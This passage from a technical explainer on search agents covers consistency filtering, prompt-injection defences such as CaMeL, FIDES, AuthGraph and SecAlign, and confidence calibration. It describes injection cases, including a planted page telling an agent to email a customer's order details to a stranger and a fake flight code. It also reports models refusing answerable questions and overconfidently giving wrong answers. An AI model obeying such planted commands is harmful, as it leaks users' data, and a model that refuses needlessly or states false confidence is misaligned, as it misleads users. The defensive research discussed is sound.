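| ReliabilityRAG | 70% / 68% / 60% | 70% / 66% / 68% | 76% / 70% / 76% |

With Llama3.2-3B and the attack in tenth place, ordinary RAG fell from 64% to 13%, while ReliabilityRAG fell only from 70% to 68%. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points may be chance, but the gap between these two drops is far too large to be. Mistral did worse with the attack in tenth place than in first, possibly because it gives more weight to the end of its input.

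ReliabilityRAG also kept more detail in long answers. On biographies with Llama3.2-3B, it scored 73 without an attack and 72 with an attack in tenth place, while RobustRAG scored 56 and 52. The extra steps raised the time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral on one A100 GPU.

The three models are all small and date from 2023 and 2024. Search agents tested in 2026 rarely obeyed crude commands on web pages, so ordinary RAG would probably lose much less accuracy to this attack today. A second experiment is more relevant to newer models because its planted pages contained false text but no command. With GPT-4o-mini and a planted page in first place, ordinary RAG got 45% right and ReliabilityRAG got 70%. With the planted page in tenth place, they got 55% and 76%.

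### Sampling from long lists

Checking every possible group is impractical for 50 documents, so Shen and colleagues use random samples for longer lists. Each document has a weight 0.9 times that of the one above it. The software draws two documents at a time, with probabilities set by these weights, and the model answers from each pair. After 20 draws, the software looks for the largest group of answers that don't contradict one another.

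Rank now affects the whole process instead of only breaking ties. The next table follows from the weights for a list of 50.

| Where the planted pages are | Samples with at least one |
|---|---|
| First place | 19% |
| 25th place | 1.6% |
| 50th place | 0.1% |
| Last 20 places | 7% |
| First four places | 57% |

Twenty planted pages at the bottom of the list would therefore do much less harm than four at the top.

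The experiments confirm that attacks in the top places do the most damage. Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 72% without an attack, 72% with an attack in 50th place, and 54% with one in first place. On biographies, an attack in first place lowered Mistral's score from 71 to 58, below ordinary RAG's 68. Shen and colleagues accept this weakness because they expect first place to be very hard for attackers to reach.

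### Whether a high rank is hard to capture

That expectation is most plausible for large web search engines, which have fought spam and manipulation for more than two decades. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts examine Google's top results for 458 questions. Misinformation explained the disagreement among results for only five of them. The researchers suggest that search engines usually demote or block such pages. But the questions came from existing test sets, so the share may differ for an agent's own queries.

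Even there, an attacker can post a comment on a forum thread that already ranks highly. Niche queries are also easier to manipulate because fewer genuine pages compete. Only a handful of pages might cover a new dishwasher's warranty, so a planted page could easily reach the top of the results.

An attacker can more easily get a document ranked highly in private collections, which often rank documents only by how well they match the query. Quan and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only permission to add documents. A company's shared folder may give that permission to every employee. Shen and colleagues suggest using other signals there, such as the author's seniority or the date of the last update, but an employee who can edit a document can usually change its date too.

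Xiang and colleagues had considered rank and date too easy to manipulate to count as evidence, so RobustRAG ignores both. Shen and colleagues' experiments don't settle the disagreement. Shen's team reordered Google's results with a reranker that judges relevance, because Google's excerpts were often cut short. They also placed the planted pages at fixed ranks, so the experiments didn't test how hard those ranks are to reach.

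Including reliability in the ranking may help. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, describes RAGRank, a system that adds the source's authority to each document's retrieval score. A developer can test any ranking by collecting questions with known answers on which the retrieved pages disagree, then counting how often the higher-ranked side was right.

### Using the model's own knowledge

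A model's own knowledge can help when the pages are evenly divided, or when most of them are wrong. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) have the model first write down what it knows, which may be nothing. The model then groups passages that agree, whether its own or retrieved, discards irrelevant ones and proposes an answer for each remaining group. It chooses the most reliable answer, considering where the information came from and how many passages support it.

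In one example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. From memory, it wrongly answered Zachary Levi, and one retrieved page seemed to support that answer. Four other pages named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, correcting its mistake.

Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 1,000 questions, with ten Google results for each. On 19.2% of the questions, the model was right either with the documents or without them, but not both. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer from the documents in 52.6%, so always trusting one source would have been little better than guessing. The Astute RAG method gave the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts. Its accuracy over all the questions was 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG and 54.5% without retrieval.

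The method works less well under attack because the model reads all the pages together. When Shen and colleagues tested it with a planted command placed first, the method's accuracy fell from 66% to 3% with Llama3.2-3B and from 60% to 45% with GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that is good at reasoning and following instructions.

Newer models may rely too heavily on memory. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) split questions into parts and found that models ignored the retrieved evidence in favour of prior beliefs for 28.4% of the parts of medical questions and 42.3% of the parts of HotpotQA questions. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mostly from memory when their documents were noisy, even though they were supposed to base their claims on the documents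 they cited.

This habit helps if the model's knowledge is correct. *IRB* (2026) found that models that had learned the right answer tended to keep it when the retrieved documents were wrong. But a model can't have learned the warranty on a dishwasher released after its training. If it recalls the one-year warranty on the previous dishwasher, it will add a third, incorrect answer to the comparison.

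### When the majority is wrong or there is no single answer

Software that looks for the largest consistent group of pages relies on there being one right answer that most of the pages give. Cattan and colleagues sorted their 458 questions by how the search results differed and described a suitable response to each kind of difference. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably with an ordinary prompt, when it first classified the disagreement itself, and when it received the correct classification.

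| How the pages differ | Questions | Suitable response | Ordinary prompt | Own classification | Correct classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real conflict | 161 | Answer directly | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Different answers that can all be true | 115 | Combine them | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| Some pages outdated (62) or false (5) | 67 | Give the current, correct answer | 74% | 76% | 80% |

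Classifying the disagreement first doubled the score on contested questions, where the model had often presented only one side or favoured one. It slightly lowered the score when there was no real conflict. Gemini classified only 65% of the questions correctly, so more accurate classification could help further.

Models also often fail to recognise a disagreement they can't resolve. When Schuster and colleagues named no sources for their conflicting tables and added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%.

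A consistency filter such as ReliabilityRAG could make some of these cases worse. On a contested question, it would keep the pages that share the majority view and remove the others, which the model needs to describe the debate. The majority can also be out of date. If the manufacturer extended the warranty from two years to five last month, its updated page might be the only correct one, and the filter would remove it because several older pages agree on two years.

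Two answers can also conflict because the question is incomplete. If the warranty lasts two years in one country and five in another, the contradiction test would mark the two answers as incompatible, although both are right. Shen and colleagues suggest that future systems look for more than one large, highly ranked group, then either explain each answer or ask the user a question. Here, the agent could ask where the customer bought the dishwasher.

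## Keeping retrieved text from giving the agent orders

Comparing the pages may help the agent decide whether the warranty lasts two years or five, but it doesn't stop the agent from following the line in page E that says to email the customer's order details to a stranger. That line makes no claim about the warranty, so the other pages can't contradict it. Reading page E separately would keep the line from affecting how the model reads pages A to D, but the model could still obey it.

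### Belief and authority

An agent can believe a page to any degree. If a manufacturer's site is right 90% of the time, the agent can reasonably be 90% confident in its claim that the warranty lasts two years. But the agent can't partly obey a command to send an email. A page should therefore have no authority over the agent, however relevant or reputable it is.

Better scores for relevance or reliability wouldn't solve the problem. A relevance filter might remove page E because it concerns the wrong dishwasher, but an attacker could put the same line on a page about the right one, or hack the manufacturer's site and add it to page A. Most of the defences below depend instead on where text came from.

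Researchers have tested many of these defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, along with 629 attack scenarios. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task completion here means the share of ordinary tasks the agent finishes when nobody attacks it, so a fall in this figure measures how much less useful a defence makes the agent.

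### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to mark retrieved text and explain in the prompt that marked text is data, not instructions. Hines and colleagues proposed one such method, spotlighting, in 2024. In one version, the software puts a rare symbol between all the words of a retrieved page, so no part of it looks like ordinary input.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 defences on several tests. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, spotlighting lowered attack success only from 62.5% to 53.7%, and task completion barely changed. On another test, ASB, attack success fell from 46.8% to 40.3%, while task completion fell from 77.8% to 35.2%. Spotlighting's marks take almost no effort to add, but the defence still depends on whether the model follows them.

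### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to treat instructions differently depending on their origin. Under the instruction hierarchy (Wallace et al., 2024), the model learns to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a retrieved page. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved symbols, and trains the model to follow only the instruction part.

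SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers. For page E, the preferred answer would give the warranty period and the rejected one would carry out the command to send the email. After many such pairs, the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind of answer.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested SecAlign with Llama-3-8B on four sets of injection attacks, mostly in simple text tasks such as classifying reviews. The attacks succeeded 17% to 33% of the time without a defence and 0% to 7% of the time with SecAlign. On AgentDojo, where agents use tools, *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack success rate of 3.5% and a task completion rate of 88.7% for SecAlign.

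Training therefore works much better than marking and seems to make the model only slightly less useful. But it requires access to the model's weights, and it only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in a page, so a newly worded instruction may still work.

### Origin labels inside the model

Zhang, Huang and Gu's own method, Provenance-Aware Transformers, changes the model's architecture. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, normally processes all its input in the same way, whatever the source. Here the application gives every token an origin number:

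- 0 for the operator's instructions
- 1 for the model's own earlier words
- 2 for the user's input and other permitted text
- 3 for untrusted text from outside

The model adds a learned vector for the origin to each token's embedding. It also adjusts the attention between tokens:

attention score = match between the two tokens + B(reader's origin, source's origin)

At the start of the final training stage, B is a large negative number, −δ, when one of the user's or the model's tokens attends to an untrusted one, and zero otherwise. Subtracting δ from the score multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^−δ before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. If δ were 5, a page that would have had 60% of the attention would get about 1%.

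With Llama-3-8B, attack success fell to 0.7% on test attacks similar to the training examples and to 0.03% or less on the other three sets. Switching off the adjustment to attention in the trained model raised attack success to between 68% and 90%, which was higher than with no defence.

Another model compared the modified and original models' answers to 805 general requests to check whether the modified models had become less useful. A score of 50% means the two were equally good. The modified Llama scored 48.8%, Qwen 60.9% and Mistral 42.7%. These requests contained no retrieved pages, so the scores don't measure whether the modified models can still use a page as evidence.

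This is a serious gap for search agents. In the training examples, only the injected words had origin 3, and the document around them counted as permitted text. In a real application, the developer doesn't know which words an attacker wrote, so they would have to give whole pages origin 3. The model would then largely ignore the manufacturer's warranty terms along with the command in page E. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their method also suppresses legitimate retrieved text. They suggest dividing retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted groups, but the developer would still have to decide which pages to trust.

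### Keeping the planner away from the pages

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and controls what its output can do. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed using two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads it but can't call tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL and FIDES as two systems that implement this pattern. Both combine it with information-flow control, in which software labels data and checks the labels before the agent acts.

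FIDES comes from Microsoft, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe it in detail. Suppose the customer asks how long the warranty lasts and wants the answer by email. A system of this kind would handle page E as follows:

1. The planning model reads the shop's instructions and the customer's request, both labelled trusted. It decides to search for the warranty period and email it to the customer's address, which is in the shop's records.
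2. The search returns pages A to E. The software labels them untrusted and stores them under a name, such as PAGES. The planning model sees only the name.
3. The planning model asks the second, quarantined model to find the warranty period in PAGES. That model reads the command in page E and may even try to obey it, but it has no email tool. It can only return text.
4. The software stores the returned text as WARRANTY. This is also untrusted, because anything derived from untrusted data inherits the label.
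5. The planning model requests an email with the customer's address as the recipient and WARRANTY as the body. Before sending it, the software checks that the decision to send and the recipient are both trusted. The body may be untrusted.
6. If the stranger's address somehow ends up in the recipient field, it still has its untrusted label, and the software refuses to send the email.

If the planning model opened PAGES itself, everything it produced afterwards would be untrusted, and it could no longer send email. CaMeL fixes the plan more firmly by having its planning model write a program from the user's request. That program determines which tools the agent can call.

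A second kind of label protects secrets by recording who may read each piece of data. If the customer and the shop may read the order details, and the shop and a supplier may read a wholesale price, only the shop may read a text that combines the two. The stranger isn't allowed to read the order details, so the software would block that email even if the recipient's address had come from a trusted source.

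FIDES also allows a limited exception. The planning model can require the quarantined model to answer only yes or no, and the developer can let that answer influence an action. A malicious page could then change the answer, but it couldn't insert an address or a new command.

### The cost of strict separation

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded again when Costa and colleagues switched the rules off, so splitting the work between two models wasn't enough alone. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports a less favourable result, with FIDES completing about 25% of tasks.

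CaMeL shows the trade-off more clearly. In Du and colleagues' tests, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 62.5% to 0.2%, but task completion fell from 86.0% to 42.5%. On AgentDyn, which requires the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds, the agent completed 68.3% of tasks without a defence and none with CaMeL. On DTap, which has a wider range of settings and attacks, 28.4% of attacks still succeeded with CaMeL, compared with 38.7% without a defence.

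Even careful label tracking can have gaps. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example from CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the note secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program makes no change, so the note keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high.

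Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and every operation passes labels on. A developer can mark untrusted data as acceptable only with an explicit command, "endorse", which a reviewer can find in the code. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify that untrusted data can't influence trusted data in ways the labels miss, apart from what an observer could infer from whether a program finishes.

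An agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its own checks are always on, yet it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with label checks switched off. Turning on CaMeL's checks halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

### Checking an action against what the user authorised

Other defences let the agent's main model read the pages, but they check each action before it happens. AuthGraph, by Wang and colleagues, first gives a separate planning model only the user's request and a list of tools. That model lists which tools the agent should need and where each sensitive value may come from.

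In the AuthGraph paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A malicious hotel listing contains a fake flight code, EVIL-123, and the agent tries to book that flight. AuthGraph blocks the booking because its plan allows only flight codes returned by the flight search, which were FL-456 and FL-789. A system that checked only whether the agent could book flights would have allowed it. For the warranty email, the plan would allow only a recipient from the customer's request or the shop's records, and the stranger's address appears in neither.

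The table gives Wang and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. Each cell shows attack success, then task completion.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 79% | 39% / 53% |
| Spotlighting | 23% / 73% | 28% / 55% |
| SecAlign | 2% / 76% | 9% / 55% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 53% | 0% / 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% / 76% | 2% / 51% |

SecAlign's figures are the same in the GPT-4o-mini results, so they presumably come from a separate model trained with SecAlign, which makes that row hard to compare with the others. AuthGraph reduced task completion more with GPT-4o-mini, from 50% to 37% on AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, AuthGraph took 1.9 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 9.2 times as long.

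Without the check that traces where values came from, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%. But the check fails if an attacker corrupts a permitted source, for instance by adding a fake flight to the flight search.

PROVISO, from Yan and colleagues, learns the decision from examples instead of following a written plan. Their principle is that outside text may supply values for an action but can't change its objective. In their example, the user wants to pay account B, but the invoice contains a line directing the payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but must take the recipient from the user.

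A small neural network receives the trusted text, the outside text, the proposed action and an alternative, each labelled by its role, and estimates which action would have the better outcome. In the example, it might choose between paying C and paying B, so it can stop the attack and still get the invoice paid.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against PROVISO and 3.46% against SecAlign, while PROVISO completed 87.6% of tasks and SecAlign 88.7%. PROVISO had an advantage in this comparison because it could run both candidate plans in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which few real services allow. PROVISO also needs training examples from each new setting, and Yan and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who tailored their text to it.

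*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on approvals. In one scenario, the agent should issue two refunds only if the user has given standing permission, and an attacker has planted a memory file claiming that the user did. AGATE ignores such claims and accepts permission only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the surrounding software has recorded. Each approval covers one exact action, so changing the recipient requires a new one. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

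AGATE separately checks whether the agent is sending copied material somewhere it shouldn't. In another scenario, maintenance instructions direct the agent to put a "deployment check" value into a public internet record. The value is actually a password, so the agent leaks it by following two routine steps.

This second check blocked at least one step in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work also involves copying text. In an attack scenario, it stopped an agent from permanently deleting a mailbox, but let the request through after the agent rewrote it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested 12 attack scenarios involving business tools. The targeted action occurred in all 12 on a platform where AGATE could only record it, and in two on another platform where AGATE could block it. In one of those two, the agent was sending a legitimate message. Because the platforms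 differed, these counts don't measure how much AGATE itself helped.

### Results from the laboratories

The companies that build the largest models report injection tests in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result seen up to then on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes that model as its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

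Digital Applied (2026), citing the June card, reports that in coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even a 0.41% rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because 200 independent attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed in OpenAI's tests when the attack came directly through the chat. It failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is the kind of attack search agents face.

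OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests. Du and colleagues point out that attackers have substantially weakened many earlier defences by tailoring their text to each one.

### True and false pages have the same label

An untrusted label doesn't help the agent choose between two years and five, because pages A to D all have it. In the step-by-step example, the quarantined model could pick the wrong period from page C, and the software would correctly allow the email. The customer would then receive a false answer even though the agent had followed every security rule.

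*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests this weakness with competing software packages. In one example, the publisher of a package called poolwarden falsely states in its description that development of a rival, connreef, has been frozen. An agent that has to install one of the two reads both descriptions and picks poolwarden. The false statement contains no command, and the publisher is entitled to post text in that description.

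Louck and colleagues examined 12 published defences and found that none could distinguish such a claim from ordinary marketing. The text comes from a permitted source, a package description is supposed to influence the choice, and the user asked the agent to install a package. In a test that recorded which package the agent tried to install, Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's in 43 of 72 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. In another test, the attack succeeded in all 72 cases even though the agent was told who had written each description.

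One remedy is to check whether a publisher has standing, meaning the right to make claims about a subject. A publisher may describe its own package but not a competitor's. Software can often check this by looking up who owns each package, without determining whether the claim is true. When the check was used to decide which descriptions needed attention, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices.

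However, a source with standing to make a claim can still make a false one. A publisher could lie about its own package, for example. A similar rule that let only the manufacturer make claims about its warranty would exclude the false forum post, but also the retailer's correct page. The agent would still need estimates of how accurate its sources are whenever the search didn't find the manufacturer's page.

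### Instructions that the user wants followed

Many useful pages consist of instructions. The manufacturer's page might list the steps for registering the dishwasher: open a form, enter the serial number and upload the receipt. If the customer asks the agent to follow them, a rule against acting on anything in a retrieved page would make the task impossible.

In this case, the page has only the authority the customer gave it for a particular purpose, and the software has to determine how much that is. AuthGraph handles this by letting the planning model mark a step after which the plan may change. When the agent reaches that step, the planning model receives what the agent found and can extend the plan, but only with tools listed in advance. For the registration, those tools might be able to open the manufacturer's form and upload the receipt, but not send email.

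A corrupted page could still cause the agent to misuse the listed tools, for example by sending the receipt to the wrong form. Wang and colleagues attribute such harm to the user's decision to trust the page, and so consider it outside what AuthGraph can prevent. This position is consistent, but it won't reassure a customer who asked for help with a form and couldn't have known that someone had changed the page.

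The agent could instead ask the customer to approve each step, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve things without reading them. Requests work better if they are rare and specific enough for the customer to check, such as "Send your receipt to this address?" rather than "Continue?"

### Whether a trust score should loosen a permission

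Since strict rules block so much useful work, a developer might want to relax them for pages with high trust scores. Existing permissions already reflect that risk varies by degree. For example, a shop may let an agent look up an order freely but require approval for a large refund. Du and colleagues argue that permissions for agents should take more account of measured risk. They also note that permitted actions can add up to harm. A planted log entry could make an agent restart a service over and over, even if each restart is permitted on its own.

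The RATION system combines hard rules with graded limits. A model first extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as the recipient of an email or the most the agent may spend, and the software blocks any action that breaks them. It also restricts the agent to tools used in similar past tasks. For the graded limits, the software tracks the agent's tool calls, its actions that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text it processes. If any of these exceeds the level that 95% of similar harmless runs stayed within, the software pauses the agent, prompts it to reconsider, and then raises that limit by 50%.

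In Du and colleagues' tests, RATION cut attack success on AgentDojo from 62.5% to 0.0%, while task completion fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. On DTap, it cut attack success from 38.7% to 16.5%, with almost no change in task completion.

These results support graded limits, but they don't support letting a page's trust score override a rule. RATION measures the agent's behaviour and doesn't assess how credible a page is. Its hard rules also produced most of the drop in attack success. On AgentDyn, the limits taken from the user's request reduced attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, the restriction on tools reduced it to 5.9%, and the graded limits to 1.4%.

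The main argument against loosening permissions is that attackers can raise the score. Planted pages can increase a retrieval-quality estimate, and a site can publish accurate facts until it has a high rating. Suppose an agent let any source with an estimated accuracy above 0.95 choose an email recipient. An attacker who hacked one such site could immediately choose the recipient, because the rating would still be based on what the site published before the hack. Exceptions are also hard to review afterwards. Garby and colleagues point out that when FIDES allows a yes-or-no answer, nobody can tell in a given run whether the answer was the harmless exception the developer intended or a real leak.

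The agent can safely use a low score to tighten a permission, for instance by asking before it opens a form. A high score can also matter when the user has made an action depend on a fact. Suppose the customer asks the agent to book a repair with the shop if the dishwasher is out of warranty. The customer has authorised the booking and chosen the repairer, and the pages only help establish whether the warranty has expired. The agent can book with more confidence if the manufacturer's page indicates that it has than if only a forum post does. Neither page can change the repairer or add a recipient for the customer's data. How confident the agent should be before it books depends on how bad an unnecessary repair visit would be and how bad it would be to leave the dishwasher broken.

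## Turning the signals into a probability and a decision

Once the shop's agent has searched for the dishwasher's warranty, it may have an estimate of retrieval quality, ratings for its sources and a count of how many pages agree. It still has to decide whether to tell the customer "two years", search again, decline to answer or ask a member of staff. To choose well, it needs the probability that its answer is right. The easiest way to estimate that probability is to ask the model how confident it is.

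### The model's own confidence

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and state their confidence as a percentage. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, called the expected calibration error, was above 0.4 for every model across four question sets. A model that reported 90% confidence and got half its answers right would have an error of 0.4.

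To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two bad ones. Contradictory passages did the most damage, as the models made more mistakes but stated about the same confidence as before. Passages that were merely related to the question, or irrelevant to it, made the models more confident even though they added no evidence.

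Search agents have the same problem. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on Natural Questions. The model got 15.5% right without search, 34.3% with search and 43.1% after training in how to search. On the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, its average confidence also rose, from 87.9% to 90.1% and then 94.8%. When the model could run code to solve maths problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell instead. Running a program gives definite feedback, whereas a web page can be wrong without any visible sign.

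The usual training may encourage search agents to guess. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train these agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If admitting ignorance also earns 0, guessing never lowers the agent's reward.

Xuan and colleagues changed the reward to include the stated confidence q, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
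- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the reward. The reward for a wrong answer falls as the agent's confidence rises, but a right answer always receives at least 1, however low the confidence, so the agent can't gain by giving a wrong answer with low confidence instead. Training with rewards of this kind cut the calibration error by up to 68%.

Liu and colleagues instead trained their models to follow three rules. If the passages contradict one another, the model should use its own knowledge. It should ignore irrelevant passages, and if no passage helps, it should answer from memory. Each model wrote several responses to HotpotQA questions, judging every passage before giving an answer and a confidence. The researchers kept about 2,000 responses that judged the passages correctly, followed the rules and stated a confidence close to the actual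 outcome, and trained the model on these.

The average calibration error fell from about 0.41 to 0.30. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.41 to 0.27, compared with 0.35 after training on the answers and confidence figures without the reasoning. An error of 0.3 is still large. The rule about contradictions would also work badly for the shop, because the model would fall back on its training, which includes nothing about a new dishwasher. Its answer would remain uncertain even when the manufacturer contradicts an anonymous forum post.

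Bad documents can also make a model too cautious, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025). Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it knew how to answer when it had no documents, but refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant ones. It stopped refusing when one of the ten documents was good. Models that did answer from irrelevant documents were overconfident, so a developer couldn't fix both errors by raising or lowering every confidence figure.

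Stated confidence still has some value. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, and found that this confidence predicted when the model would abstain. *DualStake* (2026) asks a search agent for its confidence after each retrieval and after the answer. Software could use these figures as one signal among several.

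### Whether the pages contain an answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes sufficiency as another signal. A set of documents is sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. The answer needn't be correct, because a system in use can't check that. Page C, the forum post that gives five years, would therefore be sufficient on its own, but pages A to D together would not, because they contradict one another and nothing in them resolves the contradiction.

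A language model can judge fairly well whether documents contain enough information to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. But an agent that refused whenever its documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes it filled a gap in the documents from memory. The models also gave some wrong answers when the documents were sufficient.

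Joren and colleagues therefore used a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. The system abstained when the combined score fell below a threshold. On HotpotQA, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, its accuracy on those was more than 5% higher than with confidence alone. For Gemma 27B, the gain exceeded 10% at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, the fitted weight for sufficiency was zero, so the label made no difference.

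A related signal is the strength of the supporting evidence minus the strength of the contradicting evidence. The method in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) abstains when this margin is too close to zero. If the support for "two years" is 0.9 and the contradiction is 0.8, the margin is only 0.1, although the support looks strong by itself.

### An early gate with three outcomes

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built one of the first systems to act on such a judgement. This is CRAG, which Zou and colleagues later attacked with planted texts. A small model scores each document's relevance to the question from −1 to 1, and the scores lead to one of three outcomes:

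- **Correct:** at least one document scores above an upper threshold. The system splits the documents into short strips and keeps the relevant ones.
- **Incorrect:** every document scores below a lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system combines the relevant strips with web results.

On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, CRAG raised Llama 2's accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9%. Adding web results to every question, without the gate, gave 52.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from cutting irrelevant text, since accuracy fell by 5.1 points without that step. Removing any one of the three outcomes lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

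*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) repeated the PopQA experiment with another language model and recorded how often each outcome led to a correct answer.

| Outcome | Share of questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

The system did worse on questions the gate labeled "ambiguous" than on those it labeled "incorrect". It had no web search in this run, so it answered the "incorrect" group from memory, which evidently worked better than relying on doubtful documents. The three labels therefore don't correspond to high, medium and low chances of a right answer, and a developer would have to measure the chance for each label.

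The chances also depend on the type of question. For questions about people's religion, the gate usually returned "correct", but only 5% of the answers were right. The documents were probably about the right person but didn't mention a religion. On a set of science questions, the gate classed 88.3% as ambiguous because it had been trained on a different kind of question.

### Fitting a probability to past cases

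A developer can do better by learning how often answers with similar signals turned out to be right. The work has four steps.

1. Collect past questions with known outcomes. For each one, record the signals, the agent's answer, whether it was right, and what the model answers without documents. Include questions that the agent declined, and have a person find the right answers to them.
2. Fit a small model that predicts right answers, using about 60% of the questions.
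3. Calibrate its output on another 20%.
4. Check the calibrated probabilities on the last 20%, which played no part in the earlier steps.

Logistic regression is a sensible choice for step 2. It gives each signal a weight, adds up the results and turns the total, z, into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁ × retrieval estimate + b₂ × source accuracy + b₃ × agreement

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Suppose the fitted constants are −3, 1.5, 2.5 and 1. The warranty search has a higher retrieval estimate than 70% of past searches, the best source for "two years" has an accuracy of 0.9, and half the pages with an answer give that answer. Then z = −3 + 1.05 + 2.25 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability is 0.69. The developer could add the model's stated confidence and the sufficiency label as signals, but each extra weight requires more data to estimate.

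For step 3, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the raw score s:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Platt scaling fits only two numbers, a and b, so a few hundred cases may be enough. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never goes down as the score rises. Suppose four equal groups of cases, ordered from lowest score to highest, have 30%, 50%, 40% and 80% of their answers right. The middle two are out of order, so isotonic regression merges them and assigns both 45%. It can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data and can fit chance variation. Neither method improves discrimination.

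### Checking the probabilities

For step 4, the developer sorts the test cases by their probability and compares each group with what happened. This is an invented reliability table for 200 cases:

| Probability | Cases | Average probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
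| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Above 0.8 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

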